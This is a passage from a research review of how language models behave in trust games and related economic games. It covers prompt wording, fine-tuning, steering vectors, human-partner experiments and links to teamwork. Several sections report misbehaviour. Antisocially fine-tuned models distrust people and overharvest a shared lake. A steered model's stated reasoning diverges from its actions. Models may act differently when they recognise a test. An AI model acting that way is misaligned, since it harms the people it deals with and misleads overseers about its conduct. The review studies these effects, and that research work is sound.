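Changing how earlier rounds were presented also had little effect. Ye and colleagues showed them to the models as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. Cooperation changed by at most 6 points for GPT-5.2 and at most 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation changed by up to 14 points, but it varied too erratically for the difference to be statistically significant.

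A model can make the same choice under two prompts without having understood that they describe the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, so no change to the similarity prompt affected its choices. Llama 3.3 70B seemed just as consistent when the suggested amount was 26 tokens, which it never took under any of the four sentences. When the suggestion was 18, it took that amount almost every time under three of the sentences, but never under the one that told it to pick whatever number it preferred.

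How much a model's cooperation shifts can depend on the kind of change. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation varied by only 8 points as the stakes grew 100,000-fold, but it fell by 78 points when its persona was presented as a bullet list.

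## Changing the model instead of the prompt: fine-tuning and steering

Since a bullet list can change a model's play as much as a new persona can, a result obtained with one prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. They can fine-tune the model by training it further, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can also steer it by leaving the weights unchanged and adding to its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt and writes an answer.

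If two copies of a model get the same prompt and one reliably sends more money, an instruction in the prompt can't explain the difference. The persona experiments leave that explanation open, because a model told to be selfish may only have been following the instruction.

### Teaching a model what its users are like

Harsh Kumar, George Eilender and Ashton Anderson adapted Xie and colleagues' $10 task for *Social Priors*, published in October 2026. They asked whether training a model on text about the people who use AI affects how it treats people.

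They began with 1,625 everyday uses of AI, such as asking for help with a literature review. Another model then wrote about 13,000 documents for each of four versions, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The versions share tasks and settings but give users different main motives. In the prosocial version, researchers use literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, while in the antisocial version they use them to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two versions, users either pursue their own legitimate goals or just want the task done.

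Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each version. After training, the antisocial copies endorsed claims about exploitative users 98% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model.

The copies then played as investors. Some prompts included a record of ten exchanges between the partner and earlier participants, in which the partner had returned either a lot (a reciprocal record) or very little (an exploitative one). The table shows the average transfer in dollars.

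| Partner and record | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reciprocal | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| AI-assistant user, reciprocal | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, reciprocal | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The antisocial copies sent a reliable AI-assistant user half as much as they sent an equally reliable person. This is what one would expect from documents that describe AI users as exploitative.

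### A person or a random device

With an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person decided how much to return and $7.19 when a random device decided. Both versions had the same stakes and the same record, and in both the other participant kept whatever wasn't returned.

Spite or a general reluctance to part with money would have lowered both transfers. When an investor sends $7 to a device that returns very little, the other participant gets most of the tripled money, which a spiteful player would avoid. The original model sent almost the same amount in both cases, so the training created the difference.

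The comparison also avoids the weakness in Xie and colleagues' choice between trusting a partner and taking a gamble, because here the partner benefits under both options.

The $7.19 sent to the device is more surprising than the $0.08 sent to the partner. Sending $0.08 is sensible when a partner has returned very little ten times, but a device with the same record is just as bad an investment. The antisocial copies may have assumed that a random device's past results don't help predict its next one. If so, the gap reflects a belief about randomness as well as distrust of people.

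One further set of copies, trained on stories about misaligned AI systems, sent little to either the person ($0.71) or the device ($1.19). Another set, trained on a rewritten antisocial collection that left out most descriptions of how AI assistants behave, sent $2.09 to the person and $9.35 to the device. The gap between person and device therefore seems to depend on what the documents said about people.

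### Results that don't fit

The antisocial copies sent $3.47 to a stranger with no record, compared with $1.54 for the original model, so antisocial training did not simply reduce trust. The prosocial copies sent even more. On a questionnaire about trusting people in general, however, the antisocial copies' average fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale.

The antisocial copies may have sent some of the extra money as a gift. In the dictator game, the original model gave a person nothing, while the antisocial copies gave $3.02 on average, though the amount varied widely between copies. The size of the increase in trust-game transfers also depends on the prompts. With another set of prompts, the original model sent about $3.50 and the antisocial copies $4.10.

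The copies' forecasts don't explain their transfers either. In a separate prompt, Kumar and colleagues asked the model to forecast how much it would get back if it sent the full $10.

| Partner with no record | Original: expected return | Original: sent | Antisocial: expected return | Antisocial: sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $11.30 | $1.54 | $9.73 | $3.47 |
| AI-assistant user | $10.60 | $0.42 | $7.04 | $3.01 |
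| AI agent | $14.48 | $1.04 | $8.83 | $5.29 |

In all three cases, the original model predicted a profit but sent little, and the antisocial copies sent more even though they predicted a loss. With a reliable AI-assistant user, the prosocial and antisocial copies both predicted they would get about $15 back, but the prosocial copies sent $8.60 and the antisocial copies sent $3.70.

How the researchers measured forecasts may account for some of this. The model chose among five ranges, and they averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability it gave each range. With the midpoints listed for one version of the test, equal probabilities would produce a forecast of $14.60, so a forecast of $15 could mean that the model favored no range.

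Longer records also had odd effects. The prosocial copies sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten. The original model sent more to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges ($3.93) than to a stranger. The models might partly copy the earlier amounts shown in the record.

Distrust of AI users in particular is one of the less secure findings. The copies trained on the rewritten antisocial documents held nearly the same beliefs about users, but they sent a reliable AI-assistant user $7.25, almost as much as the $7.95 they sent a reliable person.

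Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from another developer, with mixed results. The prosocial copies sent a stranger $3.40, the original model $2.30 and the antisocial copies $1.10, a clearer order than in Qwen. But the antisocial copies expected slightly more back than the prosocial ones did. Given an exploitative record, the antisocial copies again sent more to a device than to a person, though the amounts were only $3.50 and $1.50. They also sent the device less than the prosocial copies did, whereas in Qwen they had sent it more.

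The training changed much more than trust. On a personality test, the antisocial Qwen copies chose the answers typical of psychopathy 96% of the time, up from 2%, and their average score on a test of alignment fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. The random device makes spite an unlikely explanation for the $0.08, but the study's other results don't show whether the training changed the copies' view of people or their character.

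The same goes for a fishing game in which five agents share a lake and each can take 10 tons a month without depleting it. Five copies of the original model kept the lake from collapsing for all 12 months in each of five games. With one antisocial copy in the group, the lake collapsed early in all 15 games, after that copy took an average of 23 tons in the first month. With one prosocial copy, the lake survived in 14 of 15 games. With five prosocial copies, however, it survived in only 6 of 15, so training a model toward a positive view of people did not make it better at managing a shared resource.

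### Finding the features behind giving

Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves without showing which internal process is responsible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for that process in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024.

At each layer, the model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, and each number mixes many meanings. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the state as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as equal division. The search had four steps:

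1. Give the model two dictator-game prompts that differ in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". Record the state h at the end of each prompt and subtract one from the other: δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).
2. For each feature, which has a direction d, calculate δ · d. This measures how much of the difference lies along that feature.
3. Repeat with eight other pairs of prompts that use different sums of money or synonyms. Keep only features that rank among the top 1,000 in their layer every time and always point the same way.
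4. Take the 2,048 features with the largest average scores, out of more than eight million.

The model gave away 49% of its money when the prompt called it generous and 22% when the prompt called it selfish. To test whether the features caused this difference, Zhang and colleagues kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the "selfish" one. The most influential group was 328 features that tend to be active on questions needing several steps of reasoning. Replacing these alone cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap. Replacing 328 random features from a less relevant group cut giving by 0.6 points.

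For steering, they added up the selected features' directions, each weighted by how much its value had differed between the two prompts. This gives a vector f for each layer. They then gave the model a prompt with no persona and changed its state to

h + αf.

A positive α pushes the state towards the one that "generous" produces, and a negative α towards the one that "selfish" produces. In the dictator game, positive values moved gifts towards an equal split and negative values towards zero.

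### From giving to investing

The same vector also changed how much Llama invested in the trust game, although the researchers had derived it from dictator-game prompts alone. Llama invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1, and 2.8% with α = −1. The vector barely changed Llama's answers to three trick arithmetic questions, so it doesn't just push every number up or down.

The simplest reading of this result is that the model became more willing to give, since the vector comes from a game in which nothing can be returned. The result doesn't show that the model trusted its partner more, because nobody asked it how much it expected back.

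With no persona or steering, Llama gave away 46% of its money in the dictator game but sent only 16% in the trust game, where the money triples and some of it may return. This is puzzling, because a player motivated by generosity and hope of a return should send more in the trust game. Something about the trust-game prompt made the model send less, and steering mostly overcame that effect.

Steering also depends partly on prompts. The vector captures the effect of the words "generous" and "selfish" inside the model, so adding it resembles giving the model a persona. But unlike persona prompts, steering can help test whether Llama has merely learned to pair the word "selfish" with small gifts. A vector taken from one game also worked in others that never mention the word, which would be unexpected if Llama had learned only that pairing.

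A steering vector does not always have the effect its name suggests. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that favoured either altruism or self-interest, and used the average difference in activations between the two as an "altruism" vector. Steering with it raised dictator-game gifts from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering the other way had weaker effects, and strong negative steering also increased the gifts.

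They built a "forgiveness" vector in the same way and tested it in trust games with a partner who had earlier returned nothing. GPT-4.1 mini rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money, often around $30, and wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence. A researcher who read only the explanations would have concluded that the steering had worked.

Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects of others. These changed its predictions about a partner more than the vectors for its own altruism or forgiveness did, so the model's expectations of others seem to be partly separate from its own dispositions. Sun and Zhang tested the expectation vectors only on predictions. Steering the expectation alone and measuring how much the model transfers would help to separate trust from generosity.

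### Training a selfish investor and a moral one

Kumar and colleagues changed what a model believed about people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to change what it wanted. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, on 400 worked examples for each of two kinds of player. The self-interested player maximises its own expected payoff. The moral player follows an idea from Immanuel Kant and also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It maximises

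(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects of the other player) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

with κ set to one half.

Every example was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's move, so the trust game tests whether what the model learned carries over to a different game. Each player has two options here. If the investor doesn't invest, each gets 30 points. If the investor invests and the responder returns money, each gets between 50 and 70. If the responder keeps everything, the responder gets 80 or 90 and the investor 20 or 10.

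| Player | Invested | Returned money |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, self-interested training | 100% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, moral training | 99% | 88% |

A selfish player can have good reason to invest. If q is the chance that the responder returns money, R the payoff when they do and S the investor's payoff when they don't, investing pays when

q ≥ (30 − S) / (R − S).

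This threshold ranges from 20% to 50% across the six sets of payoffs that Lu and colleagues used. The self-interested model estimated the chance of a return at 40% to 47%, which was high enough in five of the six sets.

As a responder, the model did not consistently follow self-interest. It never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemmas, yet it returned money more than half the time in the trust game. It was also more likely to return money when keeping everything would have earned it more, which is the opposite of what self-interest predicts. It returned money in about 77% of cases when it could have kept 90 points and 33% when it could have kept 80. The model seems to have learned how to play the prisoner's dilemma but only part of the goal behind that play.

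The moral model had a similar problem. When returning money gives each player 50 points, the pair has 100 points whether or not the responder returns it. Someone equally likely to play either role then gains nothing from a rule of always returning money, so the Kantian player should follow its own interest and keep the money. Of the two sets of payoffs like this, the moral model returned money 30% of the time with one and every time with the other.

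Even this partial success went beyond what prompting achieved. When Lu and colleagues only described the two kinds of player in the system prompt, GPT-4o cooperated often as either kind and responded little to the payoffs. Without extra training, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never invested or returned money.

### From an altered model to an ordinary one

Fine-tuning or steering a model can show what changes the amount it transfers, but the same factors may not determine that amount in an unaltered model.

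Kumar and colleagues found that steering Qwen along the combined persona direction changed transfers by at most $0.09, compared with a gap of $1.66 between the prosocial and antisocial copies of the model. This counts against the explanation that training gave the copies new personas that drove their choices, even though the internal difference between the copies resembled the difference between characters such as a caregiver and a saboteur.

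Zhang and colleagues' features did change behaviour, so the case for calling them causes is much stronger. But that evidence concerns only the difference between a generous and a selfish persona, and it doesn't explain why Llama invests 16% when it has no persona.

Reading the activations of an unaltered model is more direct. Sun and Zhang did this with their altruism vector and found that Qwen 2.5-7B looked much the same with no instruction as when told to favour itself. They point out that the model may be selfish by default, or the vector may detect altruism but not its opposite.

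It is also unclear how far ordinary training data has already produced effects like these. *COOPSHIFT* found that post-training made small models less cooperative, and Kumar and colleagues instilled beliefs about users with only a small share of the training text. When antisocial documents made up 1% of that text, the copies endorsed the documents' claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. But those copies sent a stranger $4.38, more than the $3.51 sent by copies trained only on antisocial documents, so the strength of the belief did not reliably predict the transfer.

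Kumar and colleagues also asked five unmodified frontier models why people use AI. All five gave legitimate self-advancement as the most common motive, but their choices in the games differed substantially.

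## Beyond the game: human partners, working tasks and other measures of trust

How much a model sends to an imaginary partner matters mainly if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. Few studies check this, and those that do have either given the model a human partner or compared its play in the game with its behavior on working tasks or its results on other tests of trust.

### Playing against people

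Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had 195 people play two ten-round games with OpenAI's GPT-4 for a bonus of up to £2. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Battle of the Sexes, players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each player prefers a different option. People often take turns getting the option they prefer.

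GPT-4 had already failed to take turns with a program that alternated its choices. It kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only every second round and GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round, when taking turns would have earned it 8.5. From round five on, it could correctly predict the program's next move, but it began to take turns only when the prompt asked for that prediction before each choice. With human partners, the same prompt change led to more matching choices and higher scores for the participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but did not raise the participants' scores.

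In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. Defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8, but it cut the pair's total from 16 to 10. GPT-4 did cooperate again when told in the prompt that players sometimes make mistakes.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the now outdated GPT-4. Between March and June 2026, they paid 234 people to play open-ended prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. With the game's payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 35%.

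Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The no-chat games took place at a different university from the other games against GPT-5.2, but that probably can't explain a 35-point gap.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of its games, with or without chat. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first, so the low cooperation without chat reflects people's caution more than the model's. In de Melo and colleagues' game, GPT-5.2 always defected in the known last round, even with generous partners. Both results fit a player that cooperates as long as future rounds give it a reason to. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not play this way, because it didn't adjust its choices in the last round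 or when the chance of another round changed.

### Trust games for real money

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment with a trust game, which involved 2,905 people and five games. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two participants in a game, who still received the resulting money. In the trust game, the investor chose only whether to trust.

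When another person made the responder's decision, 74% of investors trusted, compared with 62% when ChatGPT made it. People in the responder's role also returned about 8% less if ChatGPT had made the investor's choice. A person would still have received the money, so they can't have reasoned that a machine has no use for it. Letting participants personalise ChatGPT's decisions by answering seven questions about their own character didn't undo these effects. However, people who didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding behaved much as they did with a person.

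Making a chatbot friendlier doesn't reliably increase users' trust either. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o that differed in warmth and humanlike style, and measured trust with a questionnaire and a trust game with real incentives. Users found the humanlike versions more human, but the effect on trust varied between countries and wasn't positive in all of them.

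Both experiments measure people's trust in models rather than models' trust in people. They still matter to anyone who uses a model as an agent, because its partners may send less no matter how trustworthy it is.

### From game scores to scientific teamwork

The most direct test of whether game scores predict performance on working tasks appeared in April 2026. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six cooperation games, none of which was a trust game. They then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports.

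Each project passed through four teams of two or three agents, which shared one budget for computing costs. The tasks were to model animal populations, find faults in sensor data, identify medical markers and map resources. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how much each grade changed, on average, when a model's game score was one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stayed the same.

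| What the game measured | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions towards averting a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawals from a pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when group members can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
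| Contributions to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All these associations are statistically clear except the one between taking from a shared resource and completeness. Only 9 of the 18 numbers have the sign expected if cooperation carried over from games to work, which is positive for effort and contributions and negative for withdrawing and taking. For example, models that contributed more to their group's pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

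The two largest coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, come from nearly identical games. A model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other, and when two predictors are strongly correlated, a regression can give them large coefficients that mostly cancel out. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens interpret the difference as sensitivity to punishment, which is possible but hard to establish from these coefficients.

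Withdrawals are the only measure with the expected sign for all three grades, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation. They come from a game in which two groups of five draw on the same 200 units, and each group's output depends on the product of its members' quality scores. If everyone withdraws 5 units, both groups fail. If everyone withdraws 6, both succeed, and anything above that is waste. Withdrawing more therefore helps up to a point, after which it is greedy. The paper describes heavy withdrawal both as using too much and as being "disengaged", although a disengaged player would withdraw nothing.

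The researchers controlled for model size, for whether the model was a reasoning version, and for scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. General ability as measured by these tests therefore can't easily account for the associations. But the analysis covers only 41 models. It contains 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, and each model's game scores are the same in all of its combinations. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so repeated projects by one model count as new evidence about the link between games and work, and the margins of error are probably much too narrow.

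One result comes closer to an experimental test of whether cooperation in the games causes good teamwork. Prompting the models to think about what others know and want made them more cooperative in the games. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt slightly improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. If cooperation in the games caused good teamwork, the prompt should have helped more.

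Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens call their finding a "predictive association" and make no causal claim. They recommend the games as a quick way to screen models, since all six take about a minute and a half to run. Before using them this way, it would help to know whether an equation fitted to some of the models can predict the grades of the others.

### Asking, investing and being persuaded

A questionnaire is even cheaper than a game, but its results don't seem to agree with other measures of trust. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, with the same model playing both partners. They tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue or a prompt describing a long collaboration. Then they measured it in three ways:

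- 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for close relationships;
- 36 investment-game prompts;
- how often the model changed its answer to a contested question when its partner argued against it.

Every way of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 barely increased their investments. Friendly conversation combined with a trusting prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Across these methods, correlations between questionnaire, investment and persuasion scores ranged from low to strongly negative, although scores within each type of measure agreed well.

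These correlations compare ways of building trust, not models. They show that a prompt that raises one measure may lower another. Models that invest more could still be easier to persuade, but three models are too few to tell. GPT-4o invested 79% in small-stakes games before any attempt to build trust, which left little room for an increase. That could hide some agreement between the measures, but it doesn't easily explain a strong negative correlation. Being persuaded may also have little to do with trust, since an agreeable model might change its answer for anyone.

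*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) compares 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Each model answered 12 questionnaire items such as "It is easy for me to trust others". Each also ran simulated teams at a fire, on a farm and in a school. In these simulations, the model repeatedly decided whether to give a task to a particular team member and was shown the result.

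Most models gave similar, fairly trusting answers to the questionnaire. Llama-2-7B reported the least trust but delegated the most, in 74% of decisions. Qwen2.5-7B reported some of the highest trust but delegated in only 24%. Models trained to be agreeable tend to endorse pleasant statements about other people, so the questionnaire may mostly measure that tendency.

Delegation itself was much more consistent across scenarios. By Plebe's figures, a single model's delegation rate typically varied by only about 5 percentage points between the fire, the farm and the school, while the 19 models' average rates had a standard deviation of about 14.5 points.

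Plebe's stability index makes some models look far less consistent than they were. It gives GPT-4o-mini a score of 1 and Llama-2-13B a score of 0. The published formula would give about 0.99 and 0.94, so Plebe must have rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Llama-2-13B's delegation rate varied noticeably, by 19 points across the three settings, but the score of 0 wrongly suggests that the model had no stable tendency.

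Models also delegated substantially less when Plebe took away their notes on how each team member had done at each task. A delegation rate may therefore stay stable partly because the simulation's setup stays the same.

### A setup that produced its own result

In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) use their own experiment to show how badly a setup can mislead. Qwen2.5 models in three sizes played buyers and sellers of hotel rooms. The experiment tested whether two marketplace rules would increase welfare, meaning the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit. One rule stopped sellers from asking about budgets, and the other stopped them from forcing extras into the basic price.

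Sellers under the rules initially had a different form for making offers from other sellers, and their buyers could accept or decline each extra separately. The rules seemed to work for every model in this setup, but these other differences may have contributed. Zhu and Chang then gave all sellers the same form and all buyers the same way of choosing.

| Model size | Welfare gain, original setup | Welfare gain, equal setup |
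|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

The remaining gain for the largest model is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhu and Chang also repeated the negotiations three times for the four buyers the rules had seemed to help most. The average gain fell from 229 to about 38, so a single run per buyer had been very unreliable.

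The sellers didn't reliably pursue profit either. An ordinary "self-interested" seller made an average profit of 57.5, while one under stronger pressure to make a profit asked more probing questions but made only 33.8. The test had only three buyers, but the result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that o1-mini earned less when told to maximise profit.

Zhu and Chang derive four checks from this experience, and these are just as useful for trust games. The first three are to show that the model responds to its stated goal, that the conditions differ only in the factor being studied, and that the result holds across repeated runs. The fourth is to distinguish creating value from moving it around. In a trust game, only the investor's transfer creates value, so a generous responder doesn't make the pair any richer, except by encouraging the investor to send more next time.

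### Stakes that exist only in the text

Economists pay their subjects because people may choose differently when money is at stake, but a model can't spend money. In the games against GPT-5.2, participants received £14.89 on average and the model received nothing.

In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) tried to reward OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the only incentive that seemed relevant to a model, the purchase of tokens to use its services. They told it that Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens if it wrote "B". If it wrote "A", he would buy anywhere from none to three times as many, so writing "A" meant trusting him.

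The model trusted in 103 of 110 games when offered real purchases, and in 26 when the prompt said the purchases were hypothetical. In a second experiment with more uniform wording, the figures were 77 and 45, so the gap fell from 70 percentage points to 29. The size of the stake made no difference.

The model couldn't check whether anyone bought tokens, and nothing in its design makes tokens valuable to it. For the model, the two versions differed only in their wording, so the experiment shows that describing a choice as hypothetical can reduce trust. This design can't test whether a real consequence would have any effect of its own.

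The size of imaginary stakes affects some newer models' trust scores. When Buyl and colleagues raised the budget from $10 to $100,000, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score before any trust-building fell from 58% to 33%. GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 71%, and DeepSeek-V3's was 75% at both budgets. Even Gemini's drop might come from a learned association between large sums and caution.

### Familiar games and obvious tests

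Models are trained on text about these games and sometimes draw on it, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it cited typical trust game results. A model playing a familiar game may therefore repeat the published solution or human average, which may not reflect how it would treat a supplier.

Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the units and the cover story in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. It can't have been reacting to one memorised prompt, but it may still have recognised the game from its payoffs, which stayed the same.

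A model that recognises a test might also behave better or worse than usual. In many trust games, researchers state in the prompt that the game is an experiment. Xie and colleagues, for example, begin theirs with "You're taking part in an experiment" and say that the money comes from "the study group". No trust-game study seems to have compared a model's transfers when it believes it is in an experiment with its transfers when it doesn't, so even the direction of any effect is unknown. The closest evidence is from the "hypothetical" prompts for text-davinci-003, which reduced trust considerably.

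### Prompts that name the goal

A prompt can also specify much of the behaviour that a study is trying to measure. In *When Trust Collides* (Li and colleagues, 2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma with language models whose prompts set the goal of maximising their own scores. The models' play can show how well they pursued that goal, but not what they would have pursued without it.

Like *BehaviorBench*, *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) states a goal only for the responder. In its investor prompt, the money "will grow" with a "Banker", which sounds more like a savings account than trusting a stranger to return it. This wording could make the model look trusting as an investor, and the goal could make it look selfish as a responder.

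Leaving the goal out of the prompt only partly solves the problem, because the model then has to infer what the user wants. In a public goods game whose prompt stated no goal, o1-mini assumed that it should maximise its own payoff. It is better to run the game with and without a stated goal and report both results.

### What people want from a model that acts for them

Whether a model's choices in these games are good depends partly on what people expect of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about 1,150 people in the UK to judge every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half judged choices made by a person, and half those made by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what people in general would consider appropriate.

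People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model. But they rated the model lower than the person for eight of the eleven possible splits, from giving nothing to giving £7. Even for an equal split, the model's rating was about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. People seem to object somewhat to a model dividing the money at all, and most when it keeps more than half for its user.

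About 1,500 people in the US judged rejections in an ultimatum game. They found it no less appropriate for a model to reject an unfair offer than for a person. They also found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only when the model offered more than half of the money. This may show a general reluctance to accept a machine's offer, since it is hard to explain as a protest against unfairness.

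A responder in a trust game resembles the dictator, because nobody can overrule the decision. If the same norm applies, most people would consider it inappropriate for a model to keep everything for its user, even if the user profits. The norm might be stronger in a trust game, since the investor has taken a risk. But these judgements were about appropriate behaviour in general, and people may want something different from an agent that handles their own money.

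### Disposition or a reading of the prompt?

Affonso describes models as having "strategic personalities", which implies that a game can reveal a lasting disposition. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, tested behavioural portability because they were concerned that play may depend on how a model interprets one particular prompt.

If play reveals a disposition, models should rank in roughly the same order when the wording, partner or task changes, even if the amounts they give change. A generous person gives more to a friend than to a stranger, but gives either of them more than a miser would. Different measures of trust should also roughly agree, and game scores should help predict how a model behaves in working tasks.

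If play reflects how a model interprets the prompt, rewording the prompt should change the ranking of models, because each may interpret the new wording differently. Measures of trust should then agree only when their prompts are similar, and a game score should be nearly useless for predicting behavior in a task described differently.

A rewording that makes every model send $2 more fits both views. A rewording that affects models in opposite ways is evidence against a disposition, and moral language may have had this effect on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Ye and colleagues' study. Buyl and colleagues' results also fit the second view, because scores agreed within each type of measure but not between types.

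Plebe's simulations support the first view, because the results differed much more between models than between the three settings (a fire, a farm and a school). But all three settings use the same instructions and system of notes, so someone who holds the second view would also expect consistent results across them.

Training experiments are less decisive than they seem, because both views allow that training can change how a model reads a prompt as well as what it tends to do. The differently trained copies in *Social Priors* do show that the prompt alone doesn't determine play.

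A disposition could also be a rule instead of a fixed level of trust. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated with people until they defected, and then defected for longer than people do. Knowing that an agent cooperates until betrayed would be useful, even though its cooperation rate would vary greatly from partner to partner. To count as a disposition, though, the rule must hold when the prompt changes, and GPT-5.2's cooperation with a copy of itself collapsed when Ye and colleagues put its persona in a bullet list.

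To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test many models with many independently written prompts, on both games and real work, and compare how much of the variation comes from the model with how much comes from particular pairings of model and prompt. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested many models on real work, but mostly used one prompt design. An alternative design did not change their overall results, which weakly supports the first view. But the average could have stayed the same while some models became more cooperative and others less so, as the second view predicts.
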